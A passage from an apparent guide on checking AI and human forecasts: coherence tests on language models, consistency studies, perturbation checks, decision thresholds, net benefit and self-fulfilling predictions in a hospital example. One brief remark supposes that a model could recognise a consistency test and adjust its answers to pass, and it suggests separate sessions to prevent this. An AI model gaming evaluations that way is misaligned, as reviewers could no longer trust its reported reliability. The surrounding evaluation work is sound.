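For prices of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They add up to 0.995, and the profit is about 0.01. The trader earns this whether or not the event happens, by moving the prices to 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

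For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the square roots are √0.15 = 0.387 and √0.35 = 0.592, which add up to 0.979, and the profit is about 0.04. Doubling the excess over 100% roughly quadruples the profit. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more. They had to choose some threshold, and this one corresponds to giving two parties probabilities of winning the same election that add up to 110%.

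The measure treats the same discrepancy more strictly when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss 100% by ten points, but the profit is 0.057, more than five times as much as for 0.5 and 0.6. That seems right for rare events, because one answer gives 1% and the other implies 11%, which is eleven times as high.

### Are coherent sources more accurate?

To find out, Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. For each of ten checks, a language model turned these questions into 500 groups of related questions. The researchers asked eight language models each question separately, with and without instructions to reason first. They then compared each forecaster's average guaranteed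 profit with its Brier score, the accuracy measure described earlier.

A positive correlation in the table means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional probability with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
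| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only one correlation is above 0.9. The researchers tried ten checks on two sets of questions with two measures of incoherence, so the highest of the 40 correlations was bound to look impressive partly by luck. But the conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, so a true correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 is plausible. These checks may do well because they are hard to pass with vague answers. A source that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

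Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, so the ten checks combined were only slightly more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting. The second measure, combined across all the checks, had higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

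Even a correlation of 0.92 only describes how forecasters differ on average across many questions. It could help a ministry choose between two AI systems, but it gives very little support to one system's 60% forecast for a particular ceasefire, because a source that is accurate overall can still be badly wrong about a single question.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent by asking it related questions and replacing its answer with the price the trader would have chosen. Some versions repeated this up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but they didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. So coherence may be a sign of a good forecaster even if increasing it doesn't improve the forecasts. Developers can also train systems to be coherent, as the experiments reviewed in *Revealed Rationality*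 (2026) show. Passing coherence checks is weaker evidence of accuracy when a system has been trained to pass them.

### Newer models

Those results come from models available in 2024. Newer models still contradict themselves when they get related questions separately. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the chance that a stock's return on the next trading day would fall in various ranges. There were 14 questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The researchers then calculated the best guaranteed profit from betting on all 14 answers at once. Per unit staked, it ran from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. (These figures are on a different scale from those of Paleka and colleagues.)

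The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, which supports the earlier finding. But coherence differed by a factor of a hundred, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models' training data also extended past the test dates, and any memory of the outcomes would have improved both coherence and accuracy. The test also covered only stock returns, which are notoriously hard to predict.

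The result can also depend on how the reviewer obtains the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B missed the negation rule by 0.12 when it wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.29 when the researchers took them from the probabilities it assigned to the first word of its answer.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave for a question and for the opposite question should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error). The researchers tried several ways to repair the forecasts, including training a smaller language model to revise them. In the table, a negative figure means that accuracy improved.

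| Repair | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Make the smallest adjustment that removes all contradictions | −2.8% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the probabilities | +4.0% |
| Average ten answers to the same question | −6.6% |
| Trained model sees related answers and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |
| Trained model sees related answers without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained model sees ten answers to the same question, with reasoning | −8.9% |

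Yuan and colleagues explain why removing contradictions can improve forecasts so little. Suppose a source gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the change makes it wrong.

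The paper attributes the larger gain to the source's reasoning, and its table supports this. The table is weaker evidence for asking related questions, since the trained model did almost as well with ten answers to the same question, and the difference was not statistically significant. A reviewer with an unexplained prediction has no reasoning to use, so averaging repeated answers looks like the best of these options.

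### Ask in separate sessions

Whether a source passes can depend on the order and setting of the questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put 30 sets of related questions to three language models. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the models' answers broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of the sets, and Gemma 4 31B's in only one of the 30. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when it got all 14 questions together.

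The models can evidently do the arithmetic when they see the earlier answers, and so can people. An analyst who has just said 60% will answer 40% to the opposite question by subtraction, even if she has no good reason for the 60%. Asking related questions together can therefore make a source look more reliable than it is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models, but it compares their probabilities for the possible outcomes of a single event, where contradictions are easier to notice.

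These studies don't show that any model recognised a test and changed its answers on purpose, but a source could. A reviewer can make this harder by asking each question in a new session with no memory of the others. With a human forecaster, it helps to leave a few weeks between related questions and mix them with unrelated ones.

### Asking the same question again

A simpler test is to repeat the question word for word. Language models choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal, and a change from 48% to 50% isn't a reason to discard a forecast. But if the answers for the ceasefire range from 35% to 70%, a ministry with a threshold of 50% shouldn't act on just the first one it got.

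Stable answers are much weaker evidence about a source's reliability than unstable ones. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, but its answers to related questions contradicted each other. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same forecasting questions in different words, and its answers differed by more than 20 points for 12.5% of them. Repeating questions word for word showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of these large differences, so the rest apparently came from the wording.

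The readmission model should return exactly 30% every time for the same record. If it doesn't, either the record has changed or the vendor has updated the model, and the hospital would want to know in either case.

### Changing one input

A reviewer can also change one fact and check whether the answer moves in the right direction. Fluri and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, which journalists had collected to investigate COMPAS. They asked the model whether to grant each suspect bail, then asked again with a better or worse criminal record and everything else unchanged. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. No sensible bail policy would do that, so the researchers could identify these errors without knowing whether the suspects reoffended.

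The hospital can try the same thing with its patient. Suppose she has had two admissions in the past year and her predicted risk is 30%. If the hospital enters three admissions instead, the prediction rises to 36%. If it enters one, the prediction falls to 26%. A doctor would expect both changes.

If the third admission had lowered her risk to 18%, the nurse would visit her with two admissions but not with three. The hospital should ask the vendor about that, but it might not be an error. The vendor's client hospitals might have enrolled patients in a home-care programme after a third admission, and the programme might have kept them from coming back. The altered record also has to describe a possible patient. A record with an extra admission but no extra days in hospital might be unlike any in the training data.

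The expected response doesn't show that the 30% is right. If the two populations differ only in their base rates, the correction used earlier turns 26%, 30% and 36% into 11%, 13% and 16%. Both sets of figures rise with each admission, but the model's are all above the hospital's 20% threshold and the corrected ones are all below it. The negation rule wouldn't reveal the problem either, since 30% and 70% add up to 100%, as do 13% and 87%. In a more extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

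A source can also fail these tests and still be very good. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, sometimes gave very different winning chances to a position and its mirror image. Fluri and colleagues found that such contradictions were rare, but each one meant that the program had misjudged at least one of the two positions.

For today's patient, the most useful input to change may be one the hospital is unsure about. If the clerks haven't settled her diagnosis code, the hospital can request a prediction with each candidate. If the predicted risks are 30% and 27%, the decision is the same either way, so the code can wait. If they are 30% and 14%, the decision could depend on the code, so someone should settle it before she goes home.

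Some changes to a question should not affect the answer. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes in which the person asking mentioned, for instance, that they had had coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes made GPT-OSS-120B's answers significantly less coherent. One of the largest effects came from a note in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. A reviewer who wants an independent answer should therefore leave their own guess out of the question.

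### Comparing with a second source

The hospital could compare the 30% with a much simpler prediction. Suppose that 14% of its patients with two admissions in the past year were readmitted within 30 days. This rate doesn't account for anything else about the patient, so her risk may well be higher. But for the 30% to be right, something else in her record would have to more than double her risk. If a doctor reads the record and can't find anything like that, the hospital has good reason to doubt the 30%.

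A second forecaster with different information can add more. Suppose another analyst also gives the ceasefire a 60% chance, and both analysts started from the 40% of past ceasefires that lasted a year. Each then found evidence that raised the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. If their evidence is entirely separate, the ministry should count both factors, which makes the odds 0.67 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 3.4, or a probability of 77%. If both analysts relied on the same intelligence report, the chance is still 60%.

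Two sources can agree only because they share information. This is especially likely with AI systems, which may have learned from much the same text and may find the same news articles. Many can also look up a prediction market and repeat its price. Yuan and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites from their forecaster's searches to keep out information from after the forecast date, and a block like that should also stop a system from looking up the price. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which studies forecasts of whether company takeovers will go through, measures how closely each model's probabilities follow those implied by market prices. A reviewer with a record of two sources' forecasts can make the same comparison, and a source that has nearly always stayed within a point or two of the other, or of the market, doesn't count as a second opinion.

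Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two analysts read the same reports and one gives the ceasefire a 60% chance while the other gives it 30%, the reports alone don't justify either figure. A ministry whose threshold for sending aid is 50% has to find out why the analysts differ before it decides.

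## Does the number justify the action it triggers?

Suppose every check so far has gone well and the patient's risk of readmission really is 30%. That alone doesn't justify sending a nurse. Whether a visit is worthwhile also depends on what it costs, what a readmission costs and how much the visit would lower the risk.

### Where the 20% threshold comes from

The hospital believes that a visit cuts the risk of readmission by a fifth, and a readmission costs it 5,000. For a patient with risk *r*, a visit therefore saves 0.2 × *r* × 5,000 on average, or 1,000 × *r*. The visit costs 200, so it pays for itself if *r* is above 20%. That is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting:

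action threshold = cost of acting ÷ (relative cut in risk × cost of the outcome)

A visit costs 200. At 30%, it saves 300, for a net gain of 100. Correcting for the hospital's base rate lowers the figure to 13%, so the visit saves only 130 and loses 70 overall.

If visits cut the risk by only a tenth, they save 500 × *r* and the threshold is 40%, so the patient shouldn't get one even if the 30% prediction is exactly right. The hospital's untested belief about its visits therefore matters as much as the vendor's model. If the hospital thinks a fifth and a tenth are equally likely, it can use the average of 15%, because the saving is proportional to the effect. The threshold is then about 27%, and visiting this patient gains 25.

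Acting on a prediction can cause harm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the threshold for giving the drug is a predicted risk of 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%.

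A threshold also implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. Because the odds at 20% are one to four, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The hospital's figures have the same ratio. A visit to a patient who would otherwise come back gains 800 on average (1,000 − 200), and a visit to one who wouldn't loses 200. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calculates the threshold by dividing the loss by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here gives 200/(200 + 800), or 20%.

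The 5,000 covers the hospital's cost of a readmission but not the burden on the patient. If the hospital valued sparing her that burden at another 3,000, the threshold would fall to 12.5%, and even a 13% risk would narrowly justify a visit. Testing the model can't settle whether the hospital should value it that way. A reviewer who finds a threshold in a procedure manual should ask which costs and what effect of the action it was based on. If nobody knows, the reviewer can't tell whether a predicted risk of 30% is high enough to act on, however accurate the prediction is.

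### Net benefit

Net benefit measures what a whole set of decisions achieves. It counts the true positives, meaning the flagged patients who would come back without a visit, and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the odds at the threshold:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × threshold odds) ÷ patients assessed

At a threshold of 20% the odds are 0.25, so four unnecessary visits cancel out one useful one.

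Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and the model gives 100 of them a 30% risk and everyone else less than 20%. If the true risk of those 100 is 13%, then 13 would come back without a visit and 87 wouldn't. The net benefit is (13 − 87 × 0.25)/1,000, or −0.00875. Visiting nobody has a net benefit of zero, so the hospital would do better without the model. The 100 visits cost 20,000 and save 13 × 1,000 = 13,000, for a loss of 7,000. The two results agree, because a net benefit of −0.00875 per patient is a loss of 8.75 true positives per 1,000 patients, and each true positive is worth 800.

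If the 30% were right, the same 100 visits would gain 10,000. Visiting all 1,000 patients, of whom 80 would come back, would cost 200,000 and save 80,000. Following the model is much better than visiting everybody and slightly worse than visiting nobody. A vendor could truthfully advertise only the first comparison.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, point out that neither discrimination nor calibration shows whether using a model at a given threshold is better than treating everyone or no one. They also cite a 2016 proof that if the stated risks match the observed rates at every level of risk, decisions based on the model can't have a lower net benefit than either default. The hospital's loss of 7,000 therefore comes entirely from the model's poor calibration.

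Correcting the base rate can turn a loss into a gain, as the 10,000 discharges from the earlier tables show. If the hospital differs from the vendor's clients only in its base rate, 3,550 patients have a stated risk of 30% or 50%, and 560 of them would come back. Visiting them all loses 150,000. After the correction, only the 775 patients with a stated risk of 50% are still above the threshold, and their true risk is 26%. Visiting only them gains 45,000.

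False alarms can be worth tolerating if each one does little harm. In one test described earlier, a sepsis alert gave 24 false alarms for every correct one. An alert like that does more good than harm overall if a correct alert does more than 24 times as much good as a false one does harm. That may be true if the alert prompts a glance at a chart, but it probably isn't if the alert prompts a course of antibiotics.

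### When there aren't enough nurses

The threshold rises when the nurse doesn't have time to visit everyone above it. Suppose 100 patients qualify and she has time for 50. Each visit then displaces another, so its cost includes what the displaced visit would have gained. If that was 100, the full cost of a visit is 300, and only patients with a risk above 30% should get one. The threshold can also fall in a quiet week. If the hospital pays the nurse anyway and she has nothing else to do, a visit may cost only 50 in travel, which lowers the threshold to 5%.

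Many organisations set the threshold so that the number of flagged cases fits the staff they have. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) describes this as how hospitals choose a threshold for readmission programmes. This method prevents overload, but it doesn't show that the visits are worth making. If a nurse has exactly enough time to visit 100 patients with a 13% risk, the hospital still loses 70 on each visit. A reviewer should first work out the threshold from costs and effects, and use staff numbers only to decide how far above it to go.

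### A high risk doesn't show that the action will help

The hospital's calculation assumes that visits cut everyone's risk by a fifth. On that assumption, the patients at highest risk gain most, because a 50% risk falls by ten percentage points and a 10% risk by only two. But the model predicts only whether patients will come back, not how much a visit would change that risk, which is the treatment effect. Marafino and colleagues point out that a patient with a 60% risk might gain ten points from a programme while a patient with a 30% risk gains twenty, or the first might gain nothing.

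The sickest patients might gain least from a nurse's visit because some will be readmitted as their disease advances, whatever the nurse does. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, six physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that a model had correctly predicted and judged only 27 to have been preventable at discharge. If that held at the invented hospital, a visit would have to prevent about three-quarters of the preventable readmissions to cut the total by a fifth. That is a lot to expect from one visit, although doctors' opinions of what was preventable are a rough guide.

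Tr/ evidence gives the hospital more reason for doubt. Donzé, John and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, used a readmission score to select 1,386 patients at four Swiss hospitals. Half, chosen at random, got a medication review, teaching about their illness and two follow-up phone calls from nurses. Within 30 days, 21% of this group had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19% of those who got usual care. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.5 points in the programme's favour to 5.9 points against it. The hospital assumes a cut of a fifth, which in this trial would have been nearly four points, so the result is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

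More patients died in the programme group, 32 compared with 18. That was one of many secondary results and may well be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that extra care is harmless. The trial tested phone calls rather than home visits, and nearly half of the patients already had a nurse visiting them at home, so it doesn't settle the hospital's question. *Transitional care for the highest risk patients* reports a similar result from Singapore, where a follow-up programme didn't significantly reduce readmissions among 840 patients with at least two unscheduled readmissions in the previous 90 days, though patients were more satisfied.

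*Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission* cites more favourable evidence from a meta-analysis, in which follow-up guided by electronic records reduced readmissions by about 17%. With that effect, the hospital's threshold would be about 24%, so a true risk of 30% would still justify a visit. The paper also cites a trial in advanced cancer that found no difference. The hospital's figure of "a fifth" is therefore near the optimistic end of what it could defend.

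The largest example comes from Kaiser Permanente, a US health system. From 2016, its 21 hospitals in Northern California assigned every patient with a predicted risk of 25% or more to a programme of phone calls and an early doctor's appointment. An initial analysis linked the programme to about 1,200 fewer readmissions a year, but the effect seemed somewhat smaller for patients at highest risk.

Marafino and colleagues then used a causal forest to estimate the programme's effect on different kinds of patients. This method repeatedly splits patients into groups with similar records, choosing splits that make the estimated effect differ as much as possible between groups. Within each group, it compares the outcomes of patients who got the programme with those of patients who didn't. The researchers estimated that choosing patients by estimated effect rather than by risk could prevent nearly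 four times as many readmissions a year.

The "four times" estimate is uncertain. The data came from before and after the programme started, not from a randomised trial, so other changes in care could have affected the comparison. Kaiser also didn't assign patients below 25% to the programme, so the estimate for them depends on assumptions about how they would have responded. The direction is plausible, since most readmissions happen to patients who aren't at high risk, but a hospital shouldn't base its budget on the exact figure.

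### Choosing people by risk or by effect

Raji and colleagues set out the choice in general terms. An organisation can act on the people who would do worst without help, or on the people for whom help would make the most difference. Suppose the nurse has time for one of two patients:

| | Risk without a visit | Risk with a visit | Reduction | Gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 50% | 48% | 2 points | −100 |
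| Patient B | 25% | 15% | 10 points | +300 |

The nurse goes to A if the choice is based on risk, but to B if it is based on how much her help would change the outcome. The argument for choosing by effect is that limited help then prevents the most harm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which the two methods gave different results. A US programme scored people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need it, and required those with high scores to take job-search services and training. A 2003 study found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

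The argument for A is partly moral. Many people think the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even if the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. US cities, for instance, used a vulnerability score to allocate scarce housing support after a federal requirement to prioritise those in greatest need. Liu and colleagues accept that such a priority can be justified, but want organisations to choose it openly after weighing the trade-offs, instead of adopting it by default with whichever tool they bought.

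There is also a practical argument for choosing patients by risk, since risk is much easier to estimate than the effect of a visit. The hospital can estimate how likely a patient is to be readmitted if not visited by counting readmissions among similar patients who weren't visited. To estimate the effect, it needs to know what would happen to the same patients with and without a visit, but it only ever sees one of the two. Effect estimates are therefore noisier and depend on stronger assumptions. Ranking patients by poor estimates of effect could produce worse results than ranking them by good estimates of risk.

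Choosing people by how much an action is estimated to affect them can also raise fairness problems. Liu and colleagues studied supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, where defendants awaiting trial were electronically monitored. The estimated effect of supervision on failing to appear in court was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants. A rule based on that effect would therefore have changed the racial mix of the people under supervision, as well as the number who came to court.

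For the nurse's visit, the argument for choosing by effect seems stronger. Patient A has the greater need, but a visit barely meets it. Giving priority to the worst-off is a reason to find something that works for her, such as daily care or a longer stay. Raji and colleagues similarly suggest redesigning the help when it doesn't work for those who need it most. They also point out that better targeting may achieve less than helping more people.

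Sometimes a prediction is enough to decide on an action. Raji and colleagues give the example of taking an umbrella when rain is forecast. The forecast is enough because everyone knows what an umbrella does in the rain. The same is roughly true when an action is so effective that differences between people hardly matter. Liu and colleagues suggest that large cash payments to people on the verge of homelessness may be like this. The reviewer has to judge whether the effects of the proposed action are as well understood as an umbrella's, which isn't the case for a nurse's visit.

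### An accurate model that harms patients

A model can predict well, keep predicting well in use, and still make patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to reserve radiotherapy for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

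Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a low chance of survival and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In the example, it does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so the centre now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

Invented figures for 100 patients of each kind show what happens to the AUROC:

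| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse. Withholding their treatment led to twenty more deaths within six months, which made the prediction more accurate and raised the AUROC. A centre that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

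The mathematical result behind the example assumes a simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth, and there is one treatment, which each patient either gets or doesn't. Before using the model, the centre treated everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, if the centre treats patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment never does harm, the AUROC can't fall. The AUROC rises in both cases, but some patients lose a useful treatment if the centre used to treat everyone, and some gain one if it used to treat no one.

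The readmission model works in the opposite direction, because the hospital acts on patients with a bad predicted outcome. In the same simple setting, if the hospital used to visit nobody and the visits work, the AUROC falls because high-risk patients come back less often and become harder to tell from the rest. A hospital that responded by switching the model off would lose a useful tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European drug regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which can't distinguish these cases.

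Calibration is more revealing. In the table, the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% of them survive once the centre stops treating them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting was calibrated before it came into use and is still calibrated afterwards, using it has not changed any group's outcome rate. Each group's predicted risk must then equal both its old rate and its new one, so the two rates are the same. The difference between them is the change in the group's treatment multiplied by the treatment's effect, so it is zero only if the treatment stayed the same or has no effect on that group.

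Their conclusion that such a model is useless for decisions goes too far, because "nothing" here means nothing about the predicted outcome. If the centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, the same number would have survived and the model would have stayed calibrated, but those patients would have been spared the side effects. With more than two kinds of patient, a treatment could also help some people and harm others with the same score, without changing the average. The result is still a good warning about the hospital's model. If 30% of the patients with a stated risk of 30% are still readmitted after a year of visits, and the figure was right to begin with, the visits aren't preventing readmissions.

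If 24% of the visited patients come back, the predicted 30% may be right and the visits may cut the risk by a fifth, or the true risk may always have been 24% and the visits may do nothing. The hospital would gain 100 on each visit in the first case and lose 200 in the second, but its records of visited patients would look identical.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Raji and colleagues stress that a number can affect an outcome only through somebody's decision. In the hospital, that is the decision to send a nurse. A public forecast may influence many people's decisions. Suppose the analyst publishes a low probability that the ceasefire will last. If both armies read the forecast, each may prepare to fight before the other does, which makes a breakdown more likely. But foreign governments may also read it and send monitors, which would reduce that risk.

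When a published forecast affects the outcome, it can be unclear which forecast would be accurate. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a ceasefire lasts, and the actual chance is 20% plus half of whatever she publishes. If she publishes 60%, the chance becomes 50%, and if she publishes 20%, it becomes 30%. Only a forecast of 40% matches the resulting chance. Publishing 60% gives peace a better chance than publishing 40%, so the most accurate forecast isn't the most useful one. A reviewer who later scores her record would mark her down for the 60%. For forecasts that many people act on, the reviewer should at least ask who else will see the number and what they are likely to do about it.

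Past decisions also affect the data developers use to build the next model. Suppose a group of patients has a 22% risk without a visit. The hospital visits them, and 17.6% come back. If the vendor retrains the model on that year's data without recording the visits, the new model predicts a 17.6% risk for these patients. That prediction fits the data perfectly, but the visits have lowered it below the threshold, so the hospital stops visiting these patients and their risk returns to 22%.

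A model can also overestimate today's risk if it learned from data that predate an improvement, such as bail reform. Raji and colleagues call these estimates "zombie predictions". One remedy is to build models that estimate the risk both with and without the action. That requires records of who got the action, which a buyer can ask the vendor about. Sometimes the action prevents anyone from observing the outcome. A court that detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have appeared for trial, and a bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

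### What a trial of the whole policy can show

The hospital's policy consists of the model, the threshold, the visit and whatever staff do in response. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial to find out whether a policy like this helps patients. Some caregivers, chosen at random, get access to the model and others don't. Comparing their patients' outcomes shows whether using the model made a difference, even if its probabilities were wrong. Comparing this year with last year is easier, but the evidence is weaker because a new discharge procedure or a mild winter could also explain fewer readmissions.

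A trial's findings depend on what it randomises. Donzé and colleagues randomised the programme among patients who already had high scores, so their trial tested the programme and couldn't show whether the score was a good way to choose patients. To test the score, the hospital could use the model to choose patients on some wards and the ward sister's judgement on others, with the same number of visits on each. To learn whether visits help low-risk patients more, it would also have to offer visits to some low-risk patients at random.

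A trial of the whole policy can fail without showing which part was at fault. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the employment programme with the greatest estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Such a trial provides little evidence of whether the recommendations were good, so the hospital should record whether each flagged patient got a visit.

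Trials also need many patients. The hospital would need about 850 patients with visits and 850 without for an 80% chance of detecting a cut from 30% to 24%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the risk is really 13%, it would need about 2,400 in each group, and more still if it randomised whole wards. With 100 flagged patients per 1,000 discharges, it would take at least 48,000 discharges to find that many. Most hospitals would have to join a larger trial or rely on results from one run elsewhere.

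### What is checking worth?

Before paying for a check, the hospital can calculate the most it could gain from one. Suppose it thinks the patient's true risk is equally likely to be 30% or 13%, and it is confident that visits cut the risk by a fifth.

| | If the risk is 30% | If the risk is 13% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit without checking | +100 | −70 | +15 |
| Don't visit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
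| Find out which is right, then decide | +100 | 0 | +50 |

Acting at once gains 15 per patient on average, and knowing the right figure first gains 50. Checking the figure is therefore worth up to 35 per patient, all of it from preventing wasted visits.

An afternoon of a doctor's time costs far more than 35, so an elaborate review of this one patient isn't worthwhile. But the same question arises for every patient with a stated 30%, and one study can answer it for all of them. If the hospital has 500 such patients a year, the answer is worth up to 17,500 a year. The earlier test on 50 past patients rejects a correct 30% about 8% of the time and accepts a wrong one about 5% of the time. The average gain with this test is 0.5 × 0.92 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 70, or about 44. The test is worth about 29 per patient, compared with 35 for a perfect check.

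The value of a check also depends on what the hospital already believes. If it were 90% sure that the 30% figure is right, visiting at once would gain 83 on average, and a perfect check would add only 7. Such a check is worth most, about 41, when the hospital is 41% sure of the 30% figure, because visiting and not visiting then look equally good. If the two candidate figures were 28% and 32%, the check would be worth nothing, since both justify a visit.

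For today's patient, the average of 30% and 13% is 21.5%, just above the threshold, so the hospital should send the nurse without waiting for a study. The same reasoning applies when someone has to choose on thin evidence. Vickers and colleagues imagine a man hurrying home whose records show that two bus routes average 30 and 35 minutes. He should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because he has to take one of them.

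The hospital could visit a random half of the patients given a 30% risk. It would give up an average gain of 15 on each patient it doesn't visit, or 7.5 per patient overall. The unvisited half would show what the risk is without a visit, and comparing the halves would begin to show whether visits work. An ethics committee would need to agree, but it is hard to object to withholding a visit that is about as likely to be wasted as to help.

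### Irreversible and very large losses

Comparing averages works for the nurse's visits because each mistake is small and the hospital makes the same decision hundreds of times. Some decisions are made less often or risk larger mistakes.

Suppose the ministry spends 10 million a year on peacekeepers to monitor the ceasefire. It is thinking of withdrawing them because the analyst gives the ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting without them. If the ceasefire lasts, the ministry saves 10 million. If it breaks down, the damage exceeds the saving by 12 million, and sending the peacekeepers back won't undo it. Withdrawing now gains 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2 million on average. By the rule used so far, the ministry should withdraw.

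But suppose an election in three months will show for certain whether the ceasefire can survive alone. The ministry could keep the peacekeepers until then, give up a quarter of the saving, and withdraw only if the ceasefire can survive without them. The expected gain is 0.6 × 7.5 million, or 4.5 million. An irreversible action therefore has to be better than waiting as well as better than doing nothing. Waiting is valuable here only because the ministry will learn something, and without better information the delay would just cost 2.5 million.

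Very large losses can also make the average a poor guide. Suppose a bank can sell a guarantee that has a 99% chance of earning it 1 million and a 1% chance of costing it 50 million. The average gain is 0.49 million. A bank with billions in capital can sell many unrelated guarantees like this and expect to come out ahead, but a bank with 40 million would fail the first time one went wrong. If it sold ten of them, it would have nearly a 10% chance of failing. The smaller bank should first rule out any option with too high a chance of ruining it, then compare the averages of the remaining options.

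The guarantee also leaves little room for error in the probability. If the true chance of the loss is 3% rather than 1%, the average gain of 0.49 million becomes an average loss of 0.53 million, and few sources have a record long enough to distinguish the two. By contrast, a two-point error in the patient's 30% wouldn't change the decision.

When the action is a precaution, doubt about the number can be a reason to act. Suppose a backup generator costs a hospital 1 million and would prevent a loss of 200 million in a long power cut, so it is worth buying if the chance of such a cut is above 0.5%. A forecaster puts the chance at 0.1%. If the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecaster has badly misjudged the grid and that the real figure is 10%, the average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. That is above 0.5%, so the hospital should buy the generator, even though the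 reviewer thinks the forecast is probably right.

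## How well do human reviewers catch wrong predictions, and would an explanation help?

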